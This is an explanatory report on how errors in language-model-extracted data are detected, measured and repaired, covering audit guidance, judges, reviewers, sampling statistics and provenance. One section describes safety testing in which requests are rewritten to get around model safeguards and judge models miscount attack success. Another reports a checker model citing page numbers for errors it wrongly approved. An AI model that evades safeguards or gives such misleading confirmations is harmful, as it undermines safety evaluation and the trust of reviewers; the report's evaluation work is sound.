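Checking each record against its source document finds hallucinations and many distortions, but finding omissions requires starting from the document and looking for what the records lack. Faulty reasoning can pass both checks, because a model can copy every clause correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

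The FRC also describes three risks that arise when several components work together. One is amplification, in which a small error becomes a large one. For example, a model might read the start date of an agreement as 1 January instead of 31 December. If software then uses that date for 40 large orders under the agreement, the one-day error moves their revenue into the next financial year.

Information can become distorted even when every component works as it should. For example, a contract might let a shop return unsold desks within 90 days if the furniture company agrees. One step condenses this to "shop may return unsold desks", and the next fills in "right of return: yes". Each step fairly summarizes the text it received, but the auditor no longer sees that the company can refuse.

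An interface risk arises when components fail to communicate as intended. If one program writes 250 to mean €250,000 and the next reads it as €250, both may be working correctly by their own rules. The FRC recommends fixed schemas for the data that components exchange, fewer unnecessary steps, and early reviews. A schema that includes a unit would prevent the misread amount, but a yes-or-no field for returns would help cause the distortion.

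Auditors can also misuse a correct output. The FRC's example is a tool that finds and summarises leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes its output for a summary of the full contracts may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

### Testing beforehand or reviewing afterwards

An audit firm can gain confidence in a tool by testing it before use, by having people review its output, or both. The FRC allows firms to do less of one if they do more of the other. If a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. A fuller review may be needed when auditors write their own prompts, because central tests did not cover those prompts and are therefore less informative. Testing matters more for these tools than for ordinary software because firms usually can't inspect a model's training data or internal logic.

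The guidance sets no maximum error rate or minimum sample size, and leaves auditors to weigh the risks using professional judgement. It even allows a higher risk of faulty output if the new procedure lowers the overall risk of a wrong audit by more than the alternatives would. That is sensible, since a person reading a small sample also misses things, but without fixed thresholds it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular firm has tested enough.

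Two of the FRC's hypothetical examples differ in how much people check the tool's work. In one, a tool summarises the minutes of board meetings, and the auditor must still read the minutes. In the other, a tool reads a company's contracts and picks which ones an auditor will examine, and nobody checks its choice contract by contract.

The contract tool divides each document into numbered passages so the model can cite the source of everything it extracts. The model then looks for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly. Some are plain, such as a refund term, a bonus or a contract length above a set limit. Others need judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once. The model assesses each of these in a separate step with its own prompt, and can refer uncertain cases to a person. An ordinary program then adds these signs up to produce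 a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

Suppose a refund term and a contingent payment each count for 3 points, and the threshold for review is 5. A contract with both scores 6, so the auditor reads it. If the model overlooks the refund term, the score falls to 3 and the auditor doesn't read the contract. If the model wrongly reports a refund term in a harmless contract that has a contingent payment, the score rises from 3 to 6, so the auditor reads that contract and discovers the mistake. The auditor therefore corrects false positives but misses false negatives.

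Suppose 100 of 1,000 contracts are risky, and the tool selects 90 of them along with 45 harmless ones. The auditor reads those 135 contracts and finds the 45 false alarms, but the ten risky contracts the tool missed are among the 865 that nobody reads. A random check of 50 of those 865 would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of the ten. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the tool missed few, because even if it had missed 50, the check would still find none about one time in 20.

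In the FRC's example, the firm deals with this risk mainly by testing the tool before using it. It tests each prompt separately, then the whole tool on contracts from different industries, with different terminology and with deliberately ambiguous terms. Specialists set the weights and the threshold. Auditors must also watch for signs in the selected contracts that the others may be riskier than expected, and the firm may have other procedures that test the same revenue. The example has no random check of the unselected contracts, though the FRC says its examples don't include every safeguard a firm should consider. Such a check would be useful, although a small one would detect omissions only if they were common.

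The FRC considers the tool's performance in tests a good proxy for its performance in use. That holds only if the contracts in the audit resemble those in the tests. A tool that missed 10% of risky contracts in testing may miss 40% at a company whose lawyers put refund terms in an appendix.

### Model judges in safety tests

Audits of AI models often depend on model-extracted evidence too. To measure how well a model resists misuse, testers send it requests it should refuse, often rewritten to get around its safeguards. They may collect thousands of answers, so a second model, the judge, labels each one harmful or harmless. Software then reports the share labeled harmful as the attack's success rate. A developer or regulator who sees that rate usually doesn't see the answers behind it.

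*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with people. The researchers attacked four open-weight models in five ways and had one judge screen the answers. People then rated 6,642 answers that this judge had flagged as harmful. They considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five flags were wrong by the human standard.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy varied with the attack, the attacked model and the subject. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

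False positives matter especially when testers make many attempts, because testers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one answer to a request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the errors are independent, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers to the same request has a 63% chance of being counted as successful (1 − 0.99^100). In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

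Judges may be more accurate on ordinary answers than these results suggest, because an earlier judge had already flagged every answer in the study, which removed the easy refusals and left a harder set. The four judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy is also a poor guide to that of the strongest current models. Measured accuracy also depends on the human standard, and people rated an answer harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

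People in the study didn't rate any answers that the first judge had passed as safe, because harmful ones were rare and finding them would have cost too much. Their ratings can therefore be used to correct an attack's success rate downwards for false positives, but not to measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed. An audit that samples only from the table has the same limitation, because it can't find what the model failed to extract.

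### Error rates that don't carry over

Testers who know a judge's error rates can correct its percentages in the same way as the share of complaints. They often measure these rates once, on a human-labelled sample, and then use them for every model they test. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows how reusing the rates can reverse a ranking.

An agent works through a task in many steps, such as opening web pages and running programs, and a judge reads the record of the run to decide whether the agent succeeded. Judges may do worse on long records. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% among the longest.

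Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful short runs, 50% of successful long runs, and 10% of failed runs of either length. The testers measure its error rates on an even mixture of short and long runs, so they estimate that it passes 70% of successful runs. They then compare an agent whose runs are always short with one whose runs are always long.

| | Short-run agent | Long-run agent |
|---|---|---|
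| True success rate | 60% | 70% |
| Rate according to the judge | 58% | 38% |
| Rate after the shared correction | 80% | 47% |

The long-run agent is better by 10 points but appears worse by 33. The correction makes the gap larger than it was in the raw verdicts. In general, the corrected rate is off by

[true success rate × (false negative rate in the sample − false negative rate for the agent) + (1 − true success rate) × (false positive rate for the agent − false positive rate in the sample)] / (1 − both error rates in the sample)

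For the short-run agent, this is 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1), or 20 points too high. This can happen even when the judge has no information about which agent it is grading and no bias towards either.

In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues applied the shared correction using the judge's exact average error rates. Its estimates were still off by up to 24.5 points on average for the worst-affected agent, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote does not always reduce errors, because on runs that the judge gets right less than half the time, a majority of independent attempts is wrong even more often.

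Separate error rates for each kind of run would help, but they require many human labels. The researchers divided runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. Even with 4,800 labelled runs, only about 80% of the runs they wanted to assess fell into groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures.

They recommend correcting each agent's average separately, using a random sample of its own runs that people have checked. In the test with four agents, this kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent, though individual estimates still varied by chance. In the test with 48 groups, checking 12% of the runs gave a typical error of about two points.

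Auditors may check the results repeatedly and stop once they seem clear, but an ordinary 95% interval is meant for a single look. In 200 simulations that recalculated the interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs, it contained the true rate at every look in only 54% of simulations. A method designed for repeated checks raised this to 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. Its guarantee applies only while the agent stays the same, so testers need a new sample after an update.

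## Who catches the errors, and how many

A wrong value usually passes through several checks before it does harm. Software tests its format and may compare it with other fields, a second model may reread the source, and a person may review the record. After that, only people who use the data or are affected by it can notice the mistake. The format and field checks come first and require the fewest resources, but they don't compare the value with the source.

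### Format checks

A type check can reject a date such as 31 February, or text in a number field. It takes very little compute, but it helps least with the kinds of fields where models make the most mistakes. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. It got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, and simple rules could catch most of the remaining errors, such as incomplete measurements. It got only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of text fields right, and the errors there were well-formed, so a type check would miss them.

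Rules that check a whole record catch more errors. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes software that copied Ukrainian legal exam questions from PDF tables. Each question should have four options and one right answer, but 40 of more than 12,000 did not. In all 40, the software had dropped an option because the letters of one word were widely spaced. After the researchers fixed this, they recovered every question. The rule would not have caught an option with the wrong text.

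### Tables that must add up

Some documents contain the same information twice, which lets software find errors in well-formed values. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro read 1,054 pages of budget tables from the Indian state of Karnataka. There was no correct database to compare the results with, but the government prints totals at every level of the budget, and the items below each total must add up to it.

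The table shows a small invented budget and two ways to misread it.

| | As printed | One digit misread | Two amounts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Travel | 35 | 85 | 145 |
| Rent | 145 | 145 | 35 |
| Sum of the items | 600 | 650 | 600 |
| Total as printed | 600 | 600 | 600 |

85 would look as plausible as 35 without the total, but if any single amount is misread, the amounts no longer add up to it. The check also works on systematic errors. A model that always reads 1 as 7 would read the rent as 745 every time, so repeated readings would agree, but the amounts still wouldn't add up to the total.

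Checking that the items in a table add up to its total misses several kinds of error. Swapped amounts pass because the sum is the same whichever label each amount has. Two errors that cancel also pass, as does a whole table in the wrong unit, because the items and the total are all off by the same factor. If the model skips a group of items together with its subtotal, only a check at the next level up can reveal the gap. If a developer keeps asking the model to try again until the table balances, the model can change a correct item to make the sum work.

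Aggarwal and colleagues ran 2,311 checks, of which 1,952 (84%) passed. The pass rate was 80% for checks that compared the sum of items with the printed total, and 96% for checks that compared totals in two different tables. Each check covered several columns for different years and failed if any column did not match, so the pass rates are not the shares of correct numbers. In one failure on page 3 of the first volume, two of the four columns matched. The software printed the page and row of each failure, so a reviewer would have 359 places to look at instead of 1,054 pages.

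The group also compared the order and nesting of the budget headings in different tables, ignoring the amounts. This can reveal a misplaced heading that doesn't change the sums. Between 74% and 97% of these comparisons matched exactly, depending on the volume.

### CONSTRUCT

Most contracts and medical notes have no totals to check, so someone has to reread them. CONSTRUCT, the scoring method from Goh and Mueller, gives this job to a language model. It sends the model the source, the schema and the extracted record in five parallel calls with different instructions:

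- One call asks the model to argue that the record is wrong and then to score the whole record.
- Two calls ask for a score for every field, one on a numerical scale and one as a choice of five ratings from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".
- Two calls ask for a list of doubtful fields and then a score for the whole record.

The software converts all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. For each of the last two calls, it gives a field 0.1 if the call listed it as doubtful and 0.9 if it didn't. A field's final score is the average of its four scores. Suppose the total on the furniture invoice gets 0.20 and 0.25 from the calls that score every field, and only one of the last two calls lists it as doubtful. Its final score is (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 4, or about 0.36.

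The score for the whole record is the average of five numbers. Three come directly from the model. The software calculates the other two from the field scores, using the harmonic mean:

number of fields / (sum of 1/score over all fields)

If 19 fields in a record score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.91, but the harmonic mean is 20 / (19/0.95 + 1/0.05) = 0.50. The lower figure is more useful here because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong.

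Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four sets of text documents and the outputs of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the checker. They measured how well the scores separated right outputs from wrong ones, and what share of the errors a reviewer would find by reading only the lowest-scoring outputs, up to the number of errors in the set. CONSTRUCT did better on both measures than the model's own token probabilities and simpler checking prompts. Dropping any one of the five calls made the separation 3% to 6% worse, and adding more calls improved it by less than 1%.

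The number of errors a company catches this way also depends on how much it reviews. Goh and Mueller write that teams can handle 1–5% of cases by hand and reliably automate the rest. That works only if the extractor is already very accurate. In their tests, even the best model got at least 23% of records wrong on every dataset, so a reviewer who read the lowest-ranked 5% would catch at most about a fifth of the wrong records, even if the ranking were perfect.

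### When the checker approves the errors

A much simpler checking method did far worse. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues deliberately inserted errors into data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and urban planning. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the data and the documents and asked it to compare them carefully. It found 2 of the 39 errors.

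| Inserted error | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication year | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
| Contents of two columns swapped | 0 of 8 |
| Contents of two rows swapped | 0 of 10 |
| Unrelated sentence added | 1 of 4 |

The model also cited page numbers to support cells it had wrongly approved, including two of the unrelated sentences. Someone who saw a page reference beside each approval would probably have trusted the approvals.

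The model is now old and the sample was small. The researchers also deliberately kept the procedure basic, checking five documents per prompt, whereas CONSTRUCT checks one at a time and requires an answer on every field. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes in AI research papers and a second GPT-5 call removed false alarms. This process found 60% of 90 inserted mistakes. The task is different, but the result suggests that a better model and procedure help a great deal.

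Checkers work best when given a narrow question and the relevant evidence. *AtomCite* (2026) presents a system that judges whether a cited page, supplied as an image, supports a claim. The system caught 97% to 99% of the errors that two human annotators had confirmed, and missed only claims that the page partly supported. A checker given only the page's extracted text missed even fewer errors but wrongly flagged nearly half of the sound claims. A company that stores an evidence span with each value can run this kind of check on every field.

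An evidence span doesn't help with a fact that the extractor left out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight checker designs on medical notes. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then compared the checker's score for each flawed note with its score for an intact copy. The designs identified the flawed note in 79% to 94% of pairs with an addition or change, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Omissions are harder to catch because the note contains no false statement for the checker to look up in the transcript of the consultation.

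Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which is an automated form of testing from document to record. The more sensitive of their two versions still flagged only 37% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. Ordinary designs that kept false alarms below 10% flagged at most 9.6% of notes with an omission, but they also had less room to reason.

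A model used as a checker also creates work for people. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), a model checked about 7,000 fields in 200 applications. About 76% of its verdicts needed no human attention because they were either right or wrong in an obvious way, but people had to examine the rest.

### Mistakes that models share

Suppose a model fills in 10,000 values and gets 200 wrong, and a second model with the same error rate reads the same documents. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about four values, so comparing their answers exposes about 196 or more of the first model's 200 errors. If the second model instead repeats 100 of the first one's mistakes, the comparison misses those 100.

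Models share many mistakes, partly because they learn from similar text and partly because some passages would mislead any reader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is larger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) contradicts the second finding, reporting that errors are about as correlated between providers as within one. If that is right, buying the checker from another company doesn't make it independent of the model it checks.

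Using a different kind of model as a checker may not catch the errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, or disagreement among the people who wrote the reference scores.

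In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, two strong models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each extracted data from studies of orthopaedic surgery. For details of the patients and operations, at least one model was fully right in about 84% of fields. In the other 16%, even someone who always picked the better answer would have stored a value that was wrong or, more often, incomplete.

A check is more likely to be independent if it works differently from the method it is checking. A second program verified the legal exam questions. It shared no code with the first and rebuilt the tables from the ruled lines and the positions of words on the page. Adding up a budget column is an independent check for the same reason.

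Chao and colleagues train small programs to recognise patterns in the extractor's internal activity that accompany wrong values, then send suspicious values to stronger models or to people. This cut the share of wrong rows from as much as 30% to below 1%. The company needs an open-weight model so that it can read the internal activity. It also needs examples of right and wrong values for training, and if a group of other models supplies these, mistakes those models share can carry over into the small programs.

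### What people catch

People who review model output often find a lot to change. In *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, reviewers amended the extracted data for 43 of 76 publications, mostly to make descriptions consistent or calculate missing figures. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that reviewers changed 31 of 68 records drafted by a model. In another batch, they found 19 errors, all in one field that the extraction software had set to "mixed" by default. Errors that follow a pattern like this are easy to correct once someone notices it.

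These figures count the errors that reviewers caught. Measuring how many they miss requires planting errors or comparing reviewers with each other. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The true figure could lie between the two, since automated reviewers also raise false alarms.

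Two reviewers who work independently can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 30 of the first one's 60 errors, so the second reviewer's 50 are probably about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 100. Together they found 80, so about 20 remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

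Reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree with a model. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, models used patients' records to calculate a score for how ill they were. The score differed from the human consensus in about a quarter of cases, and in roughly a third of those the model had correctly identified a condition that people had missed or misclassified.

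In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, reviewers who started from a model's suggestions were faster than those who read the charts unaided, and at least as accurate. Accuracy improved most clearly for details such as a family history of cancer, which unaided reviewers have to search many notes to find.

### Suggested labels

Suggestions had a more troubling effect on tasks that required judgement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods published in advance, involving 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Five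 people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

People spent longer on each excerpt when they saw suggestions, taking 66 to 91 seconds compared with 54 seconds without them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers, but did no better or worse on questions that tested whether they had understood the task.

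People's answers moved sharply toward GPT-4's when they saw its suggested labels. The majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they worked with them. The number of excerpts labeled "Basing decisions on data", a reason for getting vaccinated, rose from 4 of 200 to 19. A health department that used the second set of labels would have concluded that this reason was nearly five times as common as the first set indicated.

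Showing people a model's suggested labels also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against those of people who had worked alone and got an average F1 score of 0.47. The same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, also without any improvement in the model. A company that has staff correct a model's labels and then tests the model against the corrected labels would get similarly inflated scores.

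These were crowd workers on a subjective task, and some of the suggestions they accepted may have been better than the labels they would have chosen alone. Specialists who check facts might defer less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. An interface that requires one click to accept a suggestion and five to correct it therefore lets more errors through.

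### Reviewing the least trusted records

Suppose 10,000 records contain 200 errors, and the company can review 500 records. A random 500 would contain about 10 errors. If a checker ranks the records by how likely they are to be wrong, the top 500 might contain 140. The company would then find 70% of the errors by reading 5% of the records, assuming its reviewers recognise every error they see.

The other 9,500 records still contain 60 errors, but the company has no way to know that from the first review. It has to draw records at random from the 9,500. The chance that *n* random checks include at least one error is

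1 − (1 − 60/9,500)^*n*

With 100 checks, the chance of finding at least one error is 47%, so the company would more likely than not find none. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 473 checks, nearly as many as in the first review, and these would find only about three errors on average. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find errors in this group, but they are the only part of the plan that measures how many remain.

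Suppose all *n* random checks come back clean. The highest error rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, is the rate *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *pn* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Zhu and Kang used this to put an upper limit of 3% on their judge's error rate after 100 clean checks. For the 9,500 records, 100 clean checks would allow up to 285 errors, and 300 would allow up to 95. To lower the limit to 10 errors, the company would need a clean sample of about 2,850.

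If the 473 checks find three errors, the company can combine the two groups by weighting each by its size:

0.05 × 28% + 0.95 × 0.63% = 2.0%

Pooling all 973 checks without weights would overstate the error rate, at 14.7%, because the review deliberately looked where errors were common. The weighted estimate is still rough, since three errors in 473 checks are compatible with about 12 to 175 errors among the 9,500 records.

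In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of weighting on thousands of exam questions with known answers. They grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and drew random samples from every group. The estimates were right on average even when the model was overconfident, because the method uses confidence only to form the groups. With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got more checks, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

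The same researchers also tested whether a second model could reduce the number of human checks, once people had labelled enough examples to correct for its mistakes. Even under ideal assumptions, it helped for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on the text questions and for none on questions with images. If most answers are right, a checker that approves almost everything will usually be right too, but it does little to identify the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have required about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly.

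All of these limits are too optimistic because reviewers miss some errors. If they recognise only a third of the errors they see, as in the studies of planted errors where reviewers did worse, the company needs about 1,420 random checks instead of 473 for a 95% chance of noticing at least one error. With that many misses, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3%, not 1%. The checks also don't cover documents that never became records.

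### Errors that reach users and the public

People who use the data mostly see totals and charts, so they notice results that look absurd. Reporters could spot that a model had given about 1,100 government contracts the same value of $34 million. But a manager has no reason to question a complaint rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 10%, because 13.5% looks ordinary.

People affected by a decision often know the right answer. A supplier knows what it billed, and an applicant for a heating grant knows how old the people in the household are. They report errors without charge, but only after the wrong payment or refusal, and the reports come mostly from those who lost out. Suppose the furniture company overpays 100 suppliers and underpays another 100. If 80 of the underpaid suppliers and 5 of the overpaid ones report the error, the company learns of 85 of the 200 errors. Nearly all the reports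 concern underpayment, so a manager who relied on them would think that the software almost always errs in the company's favour.

To catch an error, people also have to know that something happened. A household that receives a refusal letter can appeal, but one that the software left off a list of eligible homes may never learn that the grant existed. Even a household with a letter can correct the mistake only if someone can tell it which stored value led to the refusal.

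## Tracing and repairing an error after it has spread

A clerk can correct the total on the furniture invoice from €7,480 to €1,480 in a few seconds, but by then the company has overpaid the supplier by €6,000. Other software may have added the wrong total to the March spending report, and someone may have sent that report to the company's bank.

### Repairing the furniture invoice

A full repair has five steps, and each depends on information that the company may or may not have stored.

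1. **Confirm the error against the source.** The clerk opens the scan and sees two desks at €740 each. If the company has thrown the scan away, it has to ask the supplier. Software should stop acting on the row in the meantime.
2. **Find every value that software copied or computed from the wrong one.** This takes stored links from the total to those values. Without them, the clerk can search for "7480", which finds copies but misses any sum that includes it.
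3. **Recompute those values, starting with the ones closest to the error.** This takes the other inputs and the version of the program that used them. If the program has changed since March, the new report may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the invoice.
4. **Tell everyone outside who holds a copy.** The company needs a list of who received which version. If it has none, it can only publish a notice and hope that the bank reads it.
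5. **Reopen the decisions.** The approval stands, because both totals are under €10,000, but the supplier owes the company €6,000. If the company didn't record which values each decision used, staff must review every decision from the period or leave them all alone.

The clerk should also look for other errors with the same cause. If the model misreads this supplier's typeface, the company can list all the supplier's invoices that the same model read with the same prompt, and check those first.

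When a rule is wrong, the last step, correcting the decisions already made under it, can take the most work. Once the city has added the missing brackets to its heating-grant rule, it can run the new rule on the 50,000 stored applications and list the 15,000 households whose result changes. But if it stored only "pay" or "refuse" for each household, it has to ask them all again whether they had a fuel allowance. The city must still decide whether to demand the money back from low-income households.

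Good links between records make it quick and cheap to recompute a result after a correction. *KAPPA* (2026) describes AI agents that use Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers. In one example, someone corrected a false lemma (an intermediate result), and the system rechecked only that lemma, which took 17 minutes and cost $5.06. Before the new report was delivered, a separate fact check found 14 errors in it, one of them major, so a notice of correction needs checking too.

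### A right label that looked wrong

Researchers completed most of these steps in a small case involving protein databases. In *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications*, Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues tested a program that sorts enzymes into classes. For each class, the program records how closely a new protein matches the most similar member of that class. It then finds the ten known proteins with the most similar sets of scores. If seven of the ten belong to a class, it gives that class a probability of 0.7.

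The researchers ran the program on 28,088 enzymes, hiding each one's label in turn. For one of them, P94598, the stored label was class 1.4.1.3, whose members can work with either of two helper molecules. The program put it in class 1.4.1.4, whose members work with only one, and gave this a probability of 1.

The program gave P94598 a high score for 1.4.1.4, and someone who trusted it would have changed the protein's label, which was correct. The researchers instead traced the score to a single very similar protein, P95544. They read the publication cited for P95544's label and found that this protein belonged in 1.4.1.3. After they corrected the label, P95544's close match with P94598 counted toward 1.4.1.3, and the program classified P94598 correctly. Their part of the repair ended when they sent the correction to the ENZYME database.

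Because the computation was repeatable, the researchers could trace the odd result to one neighbour and test the correction. The program is deterministic, so the new label must have caused the new classification. If a language model had classified P94598, a different answer on the second run could have been due to chance. But the program could not show which of the two labels was wrong, so someone had to read the publication to find out.

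The program disagreed with 222 stored labels, but most of these disagreements were probably not label errors. By looking into odd cases, the researchers found three clear mistakes in the database. In one small class, the program misclassified all 16 members, each with a predicted probability of 1, because their sequences were so similar to those of a class with 1,252 members.

### What a repairable record contains

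For the furniture invoice, a record that supports all five steps might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and version | Scan 412, first version |
| Evidence span | Page 1, the amount beside "Total" |
| Model and prompt version | Model A, prompt 3 |
| Time | Extracted 4 March, corrected 2 April |
| Review status | Corrected by a clerk; earlier value 7480.00 |
| Dependent values | Payment 311, March spending report |

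The two dates show when other programs could have read the wrong total. The review status prevents the software from replacing 1480.00 with another misreading if the company later runs a new model over its old scans.

Many databases store some of these fields. Shabih and colleagues link each entry in their solar-cell database to the paper it came from, so anyone with access to the paper can check a value. The reader still has to find the right passage, which takes longer when the paper describes several cells.

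The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for such histories called PROV. Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain its three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a scan or a number. An activity is something that uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for the activity. A shortened PROV record for the invoice could read:

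```
used(extraction_77, scan_412, -)
wasAssociatedWith(extraction_77, model_A, prompt_3)
wasGeneratedBy(total_v1, extraction_77, 2026-03-04T09:12:00)
wasDerivedFrom(march_report, total_v1)
wasDerivedFrom(total_v2, total_v1, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
```

The first three lines record that the extraction used the scan, that model A ran it with prompt 3, and that it produced the first total on 4 March. The fourth line links the March report to that total, and the last line records the corrected total as a revision of the first total.

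PROV's links point backwards in time, from the report to the total. To find everything that depends on the total, software has to search for every link that points to it. A company can easily search its own records, but the bank's links are in the bank's records. In the primer's main example, a blogger traces an error in a newspaper's crime chart to a government dataset that lacks one postal area. The agency issues a revised dataset, and the chart's maker notices it and draws a new chart. PROV can describe these steps, but it doesn't notify the chart's maker of the revision. It also permits incomplete records, so a company can follow the standard and still leave out links it will need.

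### Why correcting one database leaves the others wrong

This problem arises on a large scale when someone corrects a protein label. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating all the public sequence databases as one network. Its nodes are records, and an edge links two records when one gave rise to the other, supplied its label, or resembles it.

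The network could help find errors. Suppose six of eight nearly identical proteins are labeled as coming from a worm and two as coming from a human. The two human labels are suspicious, but ordinary checks may miss them because they often look for much rarer exceptions, sometimes as few as 1% of a group. Goudey and colleagues propose adding evidence from less similar proteins, other databases, and links showing which record came from which.

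They also want databases to store a confidence value with each label, which labelling software often calculates but discards. As a rough substitute for those values, they compared 10.6 million bacterial enzyme records with proteins whose function had been confirmed by experiment. About 2 million shared less than 35% of their sequence with any confirmed member of their class. Those labels may be right, but they have little support, so the group suggests checking them and copying them to other records less often.

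Errors in GenBank, a large public archive of genetic sequences, are hard to correct, partly because only submitters can change their records. *How Trustworthy Are the Genomic Sequences of SARS-CoV-2 in GenBank?* describes virus records from mink farms that name the wrong species of mink. A submitter promised in September 2021 to correct the error, but it was still there in August 2024. The managers of RefSeq, a selection of records that they can edit, could fix the copy there, but software that copies from GenBank would still pick up the error.

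The other obstacle is that a label copied from a similar protein often has no link to its origin. Databases usually update a record automatically if it was generated from another record in the same group of databases. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured information about the label's origin in 73%. About a tenth of those cited a record that had since been removed or merged with another. Some of the missing records were only duplicates, so their labels may be correct. Even the obvious misspelling "Putaitve" was still in 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records in 2022.

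Individual databases have since built parts of such a system, though not necessarily because of this proposal. *CyanoCyc cyanobacterial web portal* describes software that copies labels from five carefully reviewed databases to genes in related bacteria, but only when a single gene matches closely. The software keeps the replaced names in a history that users can see. According to *PomBase*, curators of that yeast database recheck old labels as they read new publications and send many corrections to the shared Gene Ontology.

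These efforts work mostly within one collection or one vocabulary. *Differences in GenBank and RefSeq annotations may affect genomics data interpretation* warns that isolated corrections can add to the confusion if other databases don't adopt them. There is little sign that the large archives have adopted correction across the network. In August 2026, *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* still described the spread of wrong labels.

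### Whether users move to a corrected dataset

People who use public datasets usually download a copy, so a correction helps them only if they download the dataset again. It is hard to tell whether they do this with miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems written in ordinary language and in Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Many had been easier than the original problems, and 16 had been impossible to prove as written.

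The corrections to miniF2F raised some scores and lowered others. The researchers had one model translate each test problem into Lean and another prove it. When they gave credit only for proofs of the real competition problem, the best pair's score rose from 49.2% on the old version to 69.7% on the simpler of two corrected ones. When they also accepted proofs of oversimplified statements, the same pair's score fell from 77.5% to 74.2%. Readers can therefore learn little from a miniF2F score unless they know which version was used.

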